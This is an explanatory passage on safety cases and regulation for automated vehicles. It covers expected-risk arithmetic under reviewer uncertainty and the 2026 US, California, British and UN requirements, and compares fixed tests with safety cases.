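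Even a rough number can still change a decision. Suppose a safety case concludes that a car will cause one fatal crash per billion miles. A reviewer is 99% confident in the argument and thinks that, if it is wrong, the rate could be one per 10 million. The expected rate is then

0.99 × (1 per billion) + 0.01 × (100 per billion) ≈ 2 per billion

Half of the expected deaths come from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. Further improvements to the car that depend on the same argument can at best halve the expected death rate, so the company might do better to pay for an independent review.

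The 99% is the reviewers' confidence in the main claim and should not be treated as a measurement. A company could test its reviewers by having them put a percentage on hundreds of narrow claims, such as how soon a car detects a cone, and later checking how many were true. If only 80% of the claims they rated at 99% were true, a regulator should discount their confidence in the main claim too. Good results would be less conclusive, because reviewers who judge narrow claims accurately may still be wrong about whether the list of hazards is complete.

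### What regulators required in late 2026

The US federal government does not require companies to prove that an automated system drives safely before they deploy it. Companies certify that the vehicle meets the ordinary safety standards for cars, which cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors. A vehicle without the usual controls may need an exemption. Bode (2026) reports that Zoox obtained one in the summer, and that NHTSA is investigating Tesla for deploying its Cybercab in Austin without going through that process. After deployment, companies must report crashes and recall defective vehicles.

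Morrison wants to add tests of driving behaviour so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements, and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. The automated-vehicle proposal NHTSA published in October 2026 was about lights, including optional cyan lamps to show a car is driving itself, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

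A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require a safety case. According to FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026), the draft covers the system's sensors, its operational design domain and how it handles pedestrians and cyclists, and would require companies to report their mileage every quarter. The mileage reports would fill the largest gap in the federal crash data. But companies would certify their own safety cases, and Consumer Reports objects that no independent party would verify them. The bill would also raise a cap on deployment from 2,500 vehicles to 90,000. By May 2026 the bill had passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11 and was waiting for the full committee, according to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026).

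Under rules California adopted in April 2026, a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and 50,000 miles without one, and prepare a structured safety case (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). It needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, such as operating on new days of the week, and each requires further mileage and safety-case work (Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must report the notice within 72 hours, or 24 in serious cases, and the state can then limit the company's fleet or routes (Particle News' *California lets police ticket driverless cars, clears testing for autonomous trucks*).

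Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for both vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and roads that are safer with the vehicles than without them. A vehicle needs authorisation before it may drive itself, and a named company remains responsible for how it drives. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then.

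The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Many European countries apply the forum's regulations when they approve new vehicles. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety over the vehicle's whole life and show that their simulators are credible (UN News, 2026). A companion proposal for worldwide rules calls for virtual, track and road tests, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

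| | Proof before deployment | Duties afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | Company certifies that the vehicle meets equipment standards or obtains an exemption | Report crashes, recall defects |
| California | 100,000 test miles, half of them driverless, and a safety case | Report traffic violations, seek a new permit for specified changes |
| Britain (from 2027) | Authorisation against a careful and competent driver | Keep meeting the authorisation requirements, cooperate with inspectors |
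| United Nations | Audited safety management, safety case, three kinds of test | Monitor the fleet and report |

The main disagreement is over whether to rely on fixed tests or safety cases. Japan's representative told a UN meeting that the drafts relied more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs). A fixed test is objective, and developers cannot argue their way to a pass. It would work well for checking whether a car stops for a school bus or stays out of a closed lane. But it covers only situations that the regulator has thought of, and developers can tune their software to pass. A safety case can cover much more but depends on the reviewer's judgement, so a regulator could sensibly require both.

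California's test miles are weak statistical evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 50,000 driverless miles without an injury crash rule out only injury-crash rates above 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human benchmark in Waymo's cities. The test miles can reveal gross faults, but the decision to launch has to rest on the safety case, and the decision to expand has to rest on evidence from the first months of service. California can already limit fleet size. It could also write the rule from the pilot into a permit, so that a company knows before its first ride how many serious crashes, over how many miles, would end its expansion.
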